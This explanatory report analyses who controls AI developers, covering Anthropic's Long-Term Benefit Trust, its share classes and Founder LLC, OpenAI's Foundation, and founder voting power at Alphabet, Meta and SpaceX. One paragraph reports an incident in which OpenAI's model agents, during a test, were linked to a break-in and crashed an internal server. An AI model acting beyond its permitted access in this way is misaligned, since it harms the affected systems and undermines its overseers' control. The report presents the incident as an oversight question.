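| Kanika Bahl | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
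| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny resigned to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees did not replace either until 2025. Other trustees left later, and the Trust does not seem to have had all five trustees for any length of time since December 2023.

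*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move weakens the claim that trustees have nothing to gain from Anthropic, because a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to please its managers, even without owning shares. Nothing suggests that the job influenced any decision Cuéllar made as a trustee.

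The trustees' expertise changed as members were replaced. Stein-Perlman's discussion identified two of the original trustees, Matheny and Christiano, as AI safety experts. Their successors brought experience in defence, law, economics and physics. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said that AI would affect fields from global health to democratic institutions. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

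That fairly describes the trustees' careers, but not necessarily their concerns. Cuéllar had co-led a California working group on advanced AI models, and Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Trustees can choose good directors without knowing how to run safety tests, but they do need to recognise when managers' reassurances about a model are weak. The four directors usually attributed to them (Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) all made their careers in business, so they may not be able to make that judgement for the trustees.

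### What outsiders could and could not read

Anyone could buy Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware, and Stein-Perlman put copies online. The copies show changes in the company's aims as well as its board. Willison (2026) found that in the 2021 version the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. The contracts detailing the Trust's power were private.

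| Document | What it covered | Public in early October 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Share classes, board seats, the Trust's votes and notice rights | Yes |
| Trust agreement | How the trustees work, and who can enforce or change the Trust | No, only summaries |
| Voting agreement | Promises about how its signatories vote | No |
| Investors' rights agreement | Investors' information rights and possible vetoes | No |

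Wording in the charter implies that the Trust had signed the voting agreement, and loops points out that this agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in a certain way. If so, they had less freedom to fill the four seats than the charter suggests. The trust agreement mattered because Anthropic had disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the charter did not contain all the rules for doing so.

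Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that Anthropic would have published the trust agreement unless its terms looked weak. The suspicion is reasonable, but private companies rarely publish such contracts, whatever their terms. Anthropic's lawyers had also described the main terms. The stronger argument for publication is that Anthropic regularly cited the Trust as a reason to rely on the company, but outsiders could not check how well the Trust was protected.

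Bilanz reported that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement, with an investors' rights agreement among the exhibits.

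## Who decides what at Anthropic since it went public?

Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors, and the co-founders have had enough votes to elect the other three. The co-founders also have a majority in almost every other shareholder vote. People who bought shares in the offering can vote, but their votes almost never change the result while the co-founders agree with one another.

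These rules come from a new charter, which Anthropic described in its registration statement of 26 October. According to Rijo, the exhibits to that filing included the founders' agreement and the trust agreement, which outsiders had been asking to see since 2023. The version Anthropic filed on 17 November, two days before trading began, describes the same share classes with the same votes.

### The five classes of shares

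| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on money | Conversion and end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share in the general vote | Full | Does not convert, no end date |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
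| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | No end date, though its terms can change |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few listed matters | None | Holders lose it if they join a competitor |

The general vote covers questions put to shareholders as a whole, including elections for the three seats the Trust doesn't fill. Class E shares carry no vote on these questions. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

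The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not change the Trust's power, because the class elects four directors however many shares it contains.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. Because these shares have no general vote, whoever runs the fund cannot use them to support the company's managers in an election. If the fund sells them to outsiders, they will generally become Class A shares, which will give the buyers votes.

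### Why the Trust's power and the founders' 50.1% are separate

The Trust alone elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, or 57% of the board. Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three, and the Trust has no vote in that election. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote. Popular AI points out that adding the two percentages together would be a mistake because they belong to different elections.

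| Question | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Who fills four of the board seats | The Trust |
| Who fills the other three | Founder LLC, through the general vote |
| Who is chief executive | The board |
| Whether to release or delay a model | Managers, under the board's supervision |
| Whether to merge or amend the charter | The board proposes, then Founder LLC can pass or defeat it |
| Whether a shareholder proposal passes | Founder LLC, through the general vote |
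| Whether to worsen Class A's special rights | The board, the general vote and a separate vote of Class A |

Either side can veto a merger. Four directors chosen by the Trust could refuse to propose a sale of Anthropic that the founders wanted, and Founder LLC could vote down a sale that those directors wanted.

Unless the charter or bylaws require more than an ordinary majority, the Trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and Founder LLC could not stop them. He would remain a director, because he holds that seat through the general vote. Founder LLC could vote him off the board but could not dismiss him as chief executive.

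Most disputes at an AI lab concern business decisions, such as when to release a model, which never go to shareholders. The founders influence those decisions mainly through their jobs and board seats, not through Class F.

### Who sits on the board?

The old investors' board seat disappeared when Anthropic went public. Zinner, who read the final prospectus, reports only two kinds of seats. The general vote fills three and the Trust fills four. The names below come from reports published in September and October 2026.

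| Who elects the seat | Director | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General vote | Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
| General vote | Daniela Amodei | President, chair of the board |
| General vote | Not named in the September draft of the filing | |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings | Lead independent director |
| The Trust | Chris Liddell | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| The Trust | Vas Narasimhan | Member of the safety and risk committee |
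| The Trust | Vacant on 7 October | |

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) reproduces an article by Reuters journalists who saw the September draft. Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat, could stay on the board only if the founders voted for her or the Trust gave her one of its seats.

Whether the Trust's directors have a working majority could depend on which of the two empty seats are filled. If both stay empty, those directors will outnumber the Amodeis three to two. If only the third general seat is filled, the board could split three to three, as it could before the listing. The Trust can prevent such a split by filling its fourth seat.

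But Zinner notes that the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, it could fill only three of the seven board seats, one short of a majority. The claim that the Trust "elects a majority" is therefore correct as a description of the seats, but it depends on this approval.

The Trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters article. Neither is a founder or manager of Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to question the company's plans.

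### What controlled-company status allows

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates. It exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of the board, so it would probably remain a controlled company even after the founders lost their 50.1%.

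Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She would not count as independent because she is the company's president and a co-founder. This is odd because Anthropic created the Trust to be independent of its managers, yet the Trust's power allows a manager to sit on this committee.

In an ordinary listed company, having a manager on the nominating committee would be a serious concern, because the committee usually picks the only candidates on the ballot and she would be helping to choose the people who supervise her. Anthropic's committee has less to decide. The trustees choose the directors for four seats, and Founder LLC can elect anyone to the other three, whatever the committee recommends.

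The committee has one connection to the Trust. According to Zinner, the trustees must notify it before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei will therefore learn who is about to join the body that elects most of the board. The notice doesn't let the committee veto an appointment, but it gives the committee a chance to object privately first.

Controlled companies must still follow other rules, such as having an audit committee of independent directors and publishing the same financial reports as any other listed company.

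### How one share always has 50.1% of the vote

Like Ines's extra share in the invented firm, Class F has no fixed number of votes. Its total rises and falls with the number of Class A shares. If Class A holders have V votes and Class F has F votes, then F must be 50.1% of the two together:

F = 0.501 × (V + F)

Moving the F terms to one side gives 0.499 × F = 0.501 × V, so F is about 1.004 × V.

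Anthropic had very roughly 9 billion Class A shares after the listing. Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $161 billion at the $83 offer price, or 1.94 billion shares, which implies about 13.3 billion shares outstanding in total. Amazon and Google's combined 28% is Class N, which leaves about 9.6 billion shares. The Class A count is lower than that because other business partners also hold some Class N shares.

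| Situation | Class A votes | Class F votes | Class F's part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the listing | 9 billion | 9.04 billion | 50.1% |
| Anthropic sells 1 billion more Class A shares | 10 billion | 10.04 billion | 50.1% |
| Instead, Amazon sells its whole stake to outsiders | 10.94 billion | 10.98 billion | 50.1% |

The 1.127 billion shares in the public offering cost $93.5 billion in total. On this estimate, they make up about an eighth of Class A and carry about 6% of the general vote.

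Founder LLC has 50.1% of all outstanding votes, so it doesn't need other holders' votes to reach the majority that Delaware law requires for a merger. Its percentage of the votes cast rises when some Class A holders don't vote. If holders of 70% of the Class A shares voted, Class F would account for about 59% of the votes cast.

Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, including director elections, "regardless of how they vote".

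The word "generally" allows for some exceptions. Delaware law requires a separate Class A vote on a charter amendment that would worsen that class's special rights, and Class F shares don't count in that vote. Some deals in which the founders had a personal interest might also go to disinterested shareholders for approval. In either vote, public investors could refuse something the founders wanted, but they could not elect a director.

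### How much of Anthropic do the founders own?

Class F shares pay nothing, so the founders' financial stake is in their ordinary shares. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.68 billion. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $20 billion per founder and $139 billion for the group.

The founders own about 12.6% of the 13.3 billion shares outstanding. But if the 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, the total is nearer 17 billion and the founders own about 10%. The larger total may include employees' options and convertible notes. *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026) cites an earlier report by The Information that each founder owned about 2%, or 14% for all seven. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10% to 14%.

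The founders direct Class F and can also vote their own Class A shares. They hold 1.68 billion of an estimated 9 billion Class A shares, or about 19%, which adds roughly 9 percentage points to their 50.1% from Class F. When all seven agree, they control about 59% of the general vote. The real figure is a little higher because Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies that Rijo found.

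### Three votes

An example scaled down to 1,000 Class A votes shows when other shareholders matter. The seven founders have 27 votes each, or 189 in total. Other shareholders have the remaining 811, and Class F has another 1,004. In this example, a challenger runs against a sitting director for one of the three general seats, with the support of every shareholder outside the founding group. For simplicity, the candidate with more votes wins.

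| Situation | Sitting director | Challenger | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven founders support the director | 1,193 | 811 | Sitting director |
| The founders are deadlocked | 165 | 1,812 | Challenger |
| Class F has expired | 189 | 811 | Challenger |

The founders don't need their ordinary shares to win the first vote. Even if they cast all 189 votes from those shares for the challenger, the director would still win by 1,004 to 1,000.

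In the second case, three founders support the director, three support the challenger and one abstains, so neither side has the four members it needs to direct the Class F votes. The rules then generally require Founder LLC to split those votes in proportion to the Class A votes. The director has 81 Class A votes, from three founders, and the challenger has 892. Class F adds about 84 votes for the director and 920 for the challenger.

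Splitting the votes this way roughly doubles each side's total but never changes the winner, so the Class A holders decide if the founders deadlock. This gives the founders a strong reason to compromise when they expect the public to disagree with them. It also gives a minority of founders some leverage, because three who prefer the public's candidate need only persuade a fourth to abstain.

The third vote assumes that the former founders have kept all their shares. They would have 189 of 1,000 votes, a large block, but a united public could easily outvote them. Even if it did, the challenger would win only one of seven seats, and the Trust would still elect four.

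### The seven members of Founder LLC

The seven members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each gets one vote on how to vote the Class F share, and any four can decide (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and all public shareholders combined.

Dario Amodei cannot direct the share alone, or even with his sister. The other five founders could vote both Amodeis off the board over their objections. The chief executive therefore has less personal power than the phrase "founder control" suggests.

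In practice, it would take a severe falling-out for the founders to vote the chief executive off the board. Reuters notes that the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020. Some of the founders also work for the chief executive, which gives them a professional reason to avoid a confrontation. Brown, for example, is Anthropic's chief compute officer. The four-vote requirement therefore protects better against one founder acting alone than against a shared mistake.

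Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, but he is not a member of the group and has no part in the 50.1%. The company acknowledges in its filing that he is "often referred to as a co-founder". After *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported his absence, Anthropic replied that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

A member can lose their place in Founder LLC in four ways, according to Reuters:

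- quitting;
- dying;
- selling too many shares;
- removal for "cause".

This list does not include dismissal without cause. If the list is complete, a founder whom the board dismissed over a disagreement could keep a vote in Founder LLC. The Trust's directors could then dismiss a founder but could not end that founder's say in who fills the three general seats.

The limit on selling shares is loose. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help direct Class F, keeping about 4.8 million shares worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. If all seven did this, they would together own about 0.25% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

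Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes, or about 1.34 billion shares in total. If they had already given these shares away, their combined stake would fall from about 12.6% to 2.5%. Their combined vote would fall only from about 59% to 52%, even if the charities voted independently.

With ordinary high-vote shares, founders who gave away most of their holdings would normally lose votes too. Class F lets them donate their holdings without giving up control. Anthropic set out the arrangement in October, saying it trusts these seven founders with the vote because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

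The drawback is that the founders would have much less money at risk. If a decision reduced Anthropic's value by $1 billion, they would lose about $126 million today, but only about $25 million after the gifts. This would make it easier for them to delay a dangerous model at great expense, but also to persist with an expensive plan that did nothing for safety. Anthropic warned in its draft filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with shareholders' long-term financial interests.

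### When Class F ends

Class F ends once the number of founders in Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. The 90-day period prevents a sudden death or departure from immediately changing who controls the general vote.

The group that directs Class F can become very small before that happens. If only three founders remain and a simple majority still decides, two of them can cast 50.1% of the vote. If the three had also given away 98% of their shares, they would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic.

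The September draft counted founders "or their successors" towards the minimum, according to Ya Libnan. If the final rules also count successors, Class F could outlast the founders' careers. How long it lasts would depend on who can become a successor and who chooses them.

When Class F expires, the general vote passes from the founders to Class A. Public shareholders would then elect three directors, decide on shareholder proposals and be able to reject a merger, even one the Trust's directors supported. Mowshowitz predicts that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, able to overrule the Trust with employees' support, and that the Trust will run it once enough founders have left. The Trust's directors would still be a majority of the board then, but the Trust would gain no new seats.

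Anthropic has arranged for its board to become staggered once Class F is gone. Directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members.

If one of the three general seats falls in each group, public shareholders could elect only one director a year, so replacing all three would take three annual meetings. Unless the charter provides otherwise, they could not speed this up by removing directors without cause. After the third meeting, they would have filled only three of the seven seats.

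While Class F exists, a staggered board would add little protection, because no hostile bidder can win the general vote. Once Class F is gone, a bidder could buy enough Class A shares to win that vote, and staggered terms would slow the bidder down. KSL connects this protection to Anthropic's long-standing concern that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian hands. Most large American companies have moved away from staggered boards this century and now elect every director annually.

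The staggered terms would matter most if the Trust lost its special power, which Anthropic's rules allow in some circumstances. All seven seats would then depend on the general vote. A shareholder with a majority of the votes could win at most three seats at the first annual meeting and would need a second meeting to take control of the board.

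## Who can outvote whom at Google, Meta and SpaceX?

Mark Zuckerberg alone has enough votes to fill every seat on Meta's board. Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do it only by voting together. No nonprofit or trust has power over these boards. The founders' control comes from shares with ten votes each, which work like Ines's twenty-vote shares in the invented firm.

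| Company | Votes per share | Who controls the vote | Part of the votes | Part of the ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Class A: 1, Class B: 10, Class C: 0 | Page and Brin together | 52.7% | At least 12% |
| Meta | Class A: 1, Class B: 10 | Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |
| SpaceX | Class A: 1, Class B: 10 | Musk | About 82% | About 42% before the listing |

### Alphabet's two founders

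Page had 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together, the two founders can replace the whole board, because all ten directors stand for election every year and shareholders can remove them without cause. If the founders disagreed, holders of the other 47.3% would decide.

The founders' 748 million Class B shares are about 6% of the company. To keep all of his votes, each founder must own at least as many non-voting Class C shares as Class B shares, which brings their combined stake to at least 12%. This rule goes back to a lawsuit, settled in 2013, over Google's plan to create Class C shares. Without it, the founders could have sold all their Class C shares and kept their votes. Under the terms in Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), if a founder with 100 shares of each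 class sells 20 Class C shares, 20 of his Class B shares become Class A shares, and each loses nine of its ten votes. Brin seems to be close to this limit. He held about 360 million Class C shares in February 2026, according to a filing on his share dealings, and about 359 million Class B shares in April.

Class C shares also let Alphabet raise money and pay employees without reducing the founders' voting power much. In June 2026, Alphabet sold $18 billion of new shares to the public, half of them Class C, and Class B's portion of the vote fell only from 58.9% to 58.8%.

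Class B shares become Class A shares when the owner sells them or dies. The main exceptions cover estate planning and transfers between Page and Brin. A founder can also leave his votes to the other, but only for nine months. Based on the April holdings, Brin would end up with about 34% of the votes if Page died, and Page would end up with about 36% if Brin died. One death could therefore end the founders' majority, whereas Anthropic's Class F lasts as long as three founders remain.

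### How to estimate the outside vote

In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to move to one vote per share within seven years. It won 31.1% support and failed. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share opposed the proposal:

1. The proposal received 3,847 million votes in favour, out of 12,370 million votes and abstentions.
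2. Subtracting Class B's 8,358 million votes from the total leaves about 4,013 million Class A votes.
3. Dividing 3,847 million by 4,013 million gives 95.9% support among Class A shareholders.

The assumption matters because people other than Page and Brin own about a tenth of the Class B shares. If all of them had supported the proposal, Class A support would have been only about 74%. That is still a large majority, so the conclusion holds as long as Page and Brin voted against the proposal.

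The same method suggests that only 40.7% of Class A votes supported Alphabet's executive pay, although the official result was 80.75%.

### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Meta had 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, published on an investor network's website, puts his stake at 61% of the votes and roughly 13% of the ownership. Unlike Page or Brin, he can win a shareholder vote without anyone else's support.

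Meta's Class B shares also generally become Class A shares when sold, so Zuckerberg cannot sell his extra votes. If he owns a fraction f of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, he keeps a majority of the votes as long as 10f is greater than 1 − f, which means he must own more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. He could sell almost a third of his shares and still outvote everyone else.

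Meta has told investors that if Zuckerberg dies, his shares will go to whomever he has designated. The heirs might not keep ten votes per share, because a transfer converts the shares unless an exception applies. If all the Class B shares converted, they would carry about 13.5% of the votes.

At Meta's May 2026 annual meeting, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management proposed giving all shares equal votes, and the board opposed the proposal, according to Boardroom Alpha. The shares represented at the meeting carried 1,758 million Class A votes and 3,423 million Class B votes, based on figures in Meta (2026). Even if all of those Class A votes had been cast in favor, the proposal would have received only about 34% of the total without Class B support.

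If Class B votes against a proposal at Meta, overall support above roughly 17% means that most outside votes favored it. A proposal with 25% support overall would have had about 74% of the outside vote. In 2019, Business Insider reported that an earlier proposal for equal votes had won about 83% of the outside vote, but Zuckerberg's shares defeated it.

Shareholders have also asked Meta to publish results by share class, starting with the 2027 meeting. This would replace the estimate with an exact figure, so the board could no longer dispute how much outside opposition it faced. ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly religious investors, points out that it would not change anyone's votes.

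### How Musk keeps control of SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June, selling 555.6 million Class A shares at $135 each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering, almost all of them from Class B shares.

Musk controls SpaceX's board. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the directors by themselves, and he has most of the Class B votes. All shareholders elect the remaining directors together, and he has most of those votes too.

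The separate Class B election would protect Musk's control of SpaceX's board even if he sold many shares. If he fell to 45% of all the votes but still had most of the Class B votes, he could lose the contests for the remaining seats and still choose a majority of the board. One share class also elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but its holder is a trust with no financial stake in the company, rather than the chief executive whom the directors supervise.

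Musk can be removed as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director only "by the vote of Class B holders", according to the prospectus, as quoted in a Reuters article in the Deccan Chronicle. He controls that vote, so the board cannot dismiss him without his consent. In an ordinary company, the board can replace the chief executive at any time. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called SpaceX's arrangement "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

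Zuckerberg has less legal protection. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, and he would have to replace them to get the job back. He could do that with his 61% of the votes, so the difference might matter only briefly. But even a brief dismissal can be very disruptive, as it was at OpenAI in 2023.

Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials who oversee large public pension funds, objected in a letter to SpaceX before the listing. They called the structure more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet and the social media company Snap. They estimated from press reports, before the final terms came out, that Musk would have 79% of the votes and 42% of the ownership. Fortune (2026) found that every provision they criticised was in the registration statement published on 20 May. SpaceX went ahead with the offering, and investors bought the shares knowing that they could not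 remove Musk.

### What Texas law changes

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. The shareholder who brought that case owned nine Tesla shares. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

A Texas law of May 2025 makes similar cases much harder to bring by letting a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for filing a derivative suit. Delaware sets no minimum for ordinary derivative suits. Tesla, which had also moved to Texas, adopted the 3% minimum that month, when such a stake was worth more than $30 billion. Almost no individual investor could meet that threshold, and even large funds might need to join together.

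The same law protects directors' business decisions unless shareholders can show serious wrongdoing, such as fraud or a knowing violation of the law. It also excludes most emails and text messages from the records shareholders can inspect.

Texas's ownership minimum for shareholder proposals would matter more if the SEC abolished its own rule. A proposal cannot overrule Musk anyway, but it can show how many other shareholders disagree with him, as the vote at Alphabet did with its founders.

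All of this weakens the other ways of challenging Musk, though it gives him no more votes. Those other ways matter more at SpaceX because other shareholders cannot win an election there. Someone who buys SpaceX shares because of its rockets or satellite internet service accepts the same limits on challenging how the company runs xAI.

### Why an internal board cannot protect a subsidiary

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and xAI is part of SpaceX. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can replace the subsidiary's directors on its own, just as Ruth could if she owned all 100 shares of the invented firm.

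Page and Brin can elect Alphabet's directors. The directors appoint Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, and can dismiss him. Pichai can replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Outside investors can buy shares in Alphabet, but not in Google DeepMind itself, and Page and Brin can outvote them.

A subsidiary can still have its own ethics or safety board, and the parent company may have good reason to listen to it, because the board can discover problems that senior managers would miss. But the parent can overrule the board, replace its members or close it down, unless a contract prevents this.

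The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Because Google owned DeepMind, DeepMind's leaders had no vote they could use to force a change.

Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are in a stronger position than an internal board because each holds special shares in the company that runs the business, and managers who dislike their decisions cannot simply cancel those shares. Meta's AI researchers work for a company that Zuckerberg controls directly, with no separate board between him and them.

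### How the founders compare with Amodei and Altman

No one at Anthropic or OpenAI can fill a board seat alone. The table compares what each person can do by voting, leaving aside their influence as managers.

| Person | Votes | Seats they can fill alone | Seats they can fill with allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | About 82% at SpaceX | All | He needs no allies |
| Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% at Meta | All | He needs no allies |
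| Larry Page | 27.4% at Alphabet | None | All, with Brin |
| Sergey Brin | 25.3% at Alphabet | None | All, with Page |
| Dario Amodei | One of seven votes on Class F, plus about 1% of the general vote | None | Three of seven, with three other founders |
| Sam Altman | One of eleven on the OpenAI Foundation's board | None | All nine at OpenAI Group, with five other Foundation directors |

Page and Brin's position is the most like that of Anthropic's founders, because they also have to agree with each other. But only two people have to agree at Alphabet, compared with four at Anthropic, and those two can fill the whole board.

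Zuckerberg could replace Meta's directors on his own if they dismissed him, but neither Amodei nor Altman could do this at Anthropic or OpenAI. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk without his consent while he holds most of the Class B votes.

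## Who can replace the people who choose the board, or take away their power?

Investors cannot vote out the people who choose the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's directors pick their own successors, and so do the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The strongest outside check on the Foundation comes from two state attorneys general, who can take its directors to court. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can probably overrule the Trust if they vote together.

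### How the Foundation's directors choose and remove each other

Besides filling vacancies, the Foundation's directors can probably remove each other, which directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. The bylaws of a nonprofit without voting members usually allow this, because otherwise only a court could remove a director. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used this kind of power in November 2023, when four of the six removed Altman and Brockman from the board. If a simple majority is still enough, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could remove the other five and choose their replacements.

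In practice, this power favours the nine directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They could remove Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two who don't. The 2025 agreements would require them to choose replacements who also aren't on that board, but the replacements could be less demanding.

The directors can also rewrite many of the rules that bind them. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a majority of a nonprofit's whole board can amend its charter, unless the charter also requires its members' approval. Six directors could, for example, make it harder to remove a director. They would have to notify Delaware's attorney general before making any significant change in governance.

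### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation because it is a Delaware corporation based in California. Either one can investigate and demand records. If directors misuse charitable assets or abandon the charity's purpose, either one can ask a court to block a transaction, recover money or remove the directors responsible. Section 284 of the Delaware Code also lets Delaware's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, though this is unlikely to happen to OpenAI.

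Neither attorney general can appoint a director or dismiss one without a court. However, the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to change a board, as happened at the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania. The trust funds a school for poor children, and its board members had chosen their own successors for years, much as the Foundation's directors do. In 2002, the trust held about three quarters of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its board tried to sell the company. The state's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale within weeks, and the board gave up the plan. Ten of the board's seventeen members left soon afterwards under an agreement with the attorney general.

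The agreements of 2025 make it easier for the attorneys general to act against OpenAI. An attorney general can now point to specific written promises, such as the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, rather than relying only on proof that directors neglected a broad charitable purpose. OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain called for it to cover how directors handle their conflicting duties and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would matter a great deal if the Foundation ever negotiated with OpenAI Group over its special shares.

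The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard these promises could be to enforce. According to the coalition, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of its models on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The models' agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. An attorney general could ask who made those decisions and whether commercial pressure affected them. But proving that directors broke the mission-only rule would require evidence of their reasons, and the decisions may never have reached the board.

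California can also punish OpenAI for safety failures under SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. If a developer breaks its own published safety framework, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. These fines would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size, and they don't change who sits on its board.

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general every four years, which gives them a very indirect say in how OpenAI treats its charitable purpose. That is still more say than an ordinary OpenAI investor has over the Foundation's board. But enforcement depends on the priorities of two elected officials, who have many other cases and may not want a long fight with a large local employer.

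### What *Musk v. OpenAI* settled

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its charitable promises as a private person. This is difficult because donors usually give up control of their money. Under California law, a charity's officers and directors can sue over a breach of its charitable purpose, as can the attorney general and anyone the attorney general authorises. A donor generally needs a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets to sue. Musk argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit devoted to the public.

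He asked a federal court to stop the restructuring while the case continued, and the judge refused in March 2025. He later sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, which he called wrongful gains. A jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

The verdict left both of OpenAI's boards in place. It also makes the attorneys general more important, because an ordinary donor or a worried member of the public would have very little chance of winning where Musk lost. Few others could claim to have founded OpenAI, funded it and received personal assurances about its future.

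### What it would take to change OpenAI Class N

Investors cannot cancel the Foundation's Class N shares, even if they all agree, but the Foundation can give up its rights voluntarily. Suppose investors offered the Foundation a large payment to let ordinary shares elect the directors. The change would take four steps:

1. OpenAI Group's board proposes an amendment to the company's charter.
2. The Foundation gives California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice.
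3. The Foundation's board approves the amendment in writing.
4. OpenAI Group's shareholders vote for it.

The nine people who sit on both boards would help propose the deal and approve it. They would have nine of the Foundation's eleven votes, so Kolter and Christiano could object but not block it. Investors would presumably support the deal because it would give them power. The only independent obstacle is the attorney general, who would have three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

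The Foundation's directors would also have to defend the price. A charity's directors cannot lawfully give away something valuable for nothing, and control of OpenAI is extremely valuable. In February 2025, before the restructuring, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which its board rejected. A future board could argue that the money from a sale would do more good than keeping control. An attorney general could answer that the Foundation's purpose concerns how AI affects humanity, and that no amount of grant money would make up for losing control of an AI developer.

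The Foundation might also surrender its Class N shares without a charter amendment. California's 21-day notice requirement covers amendments, so it might not apply to a surrender, depending on how the parties read the agreement. The Foundation should still have to notify Delaware in advance, because a surrender would be a significant change in governance.

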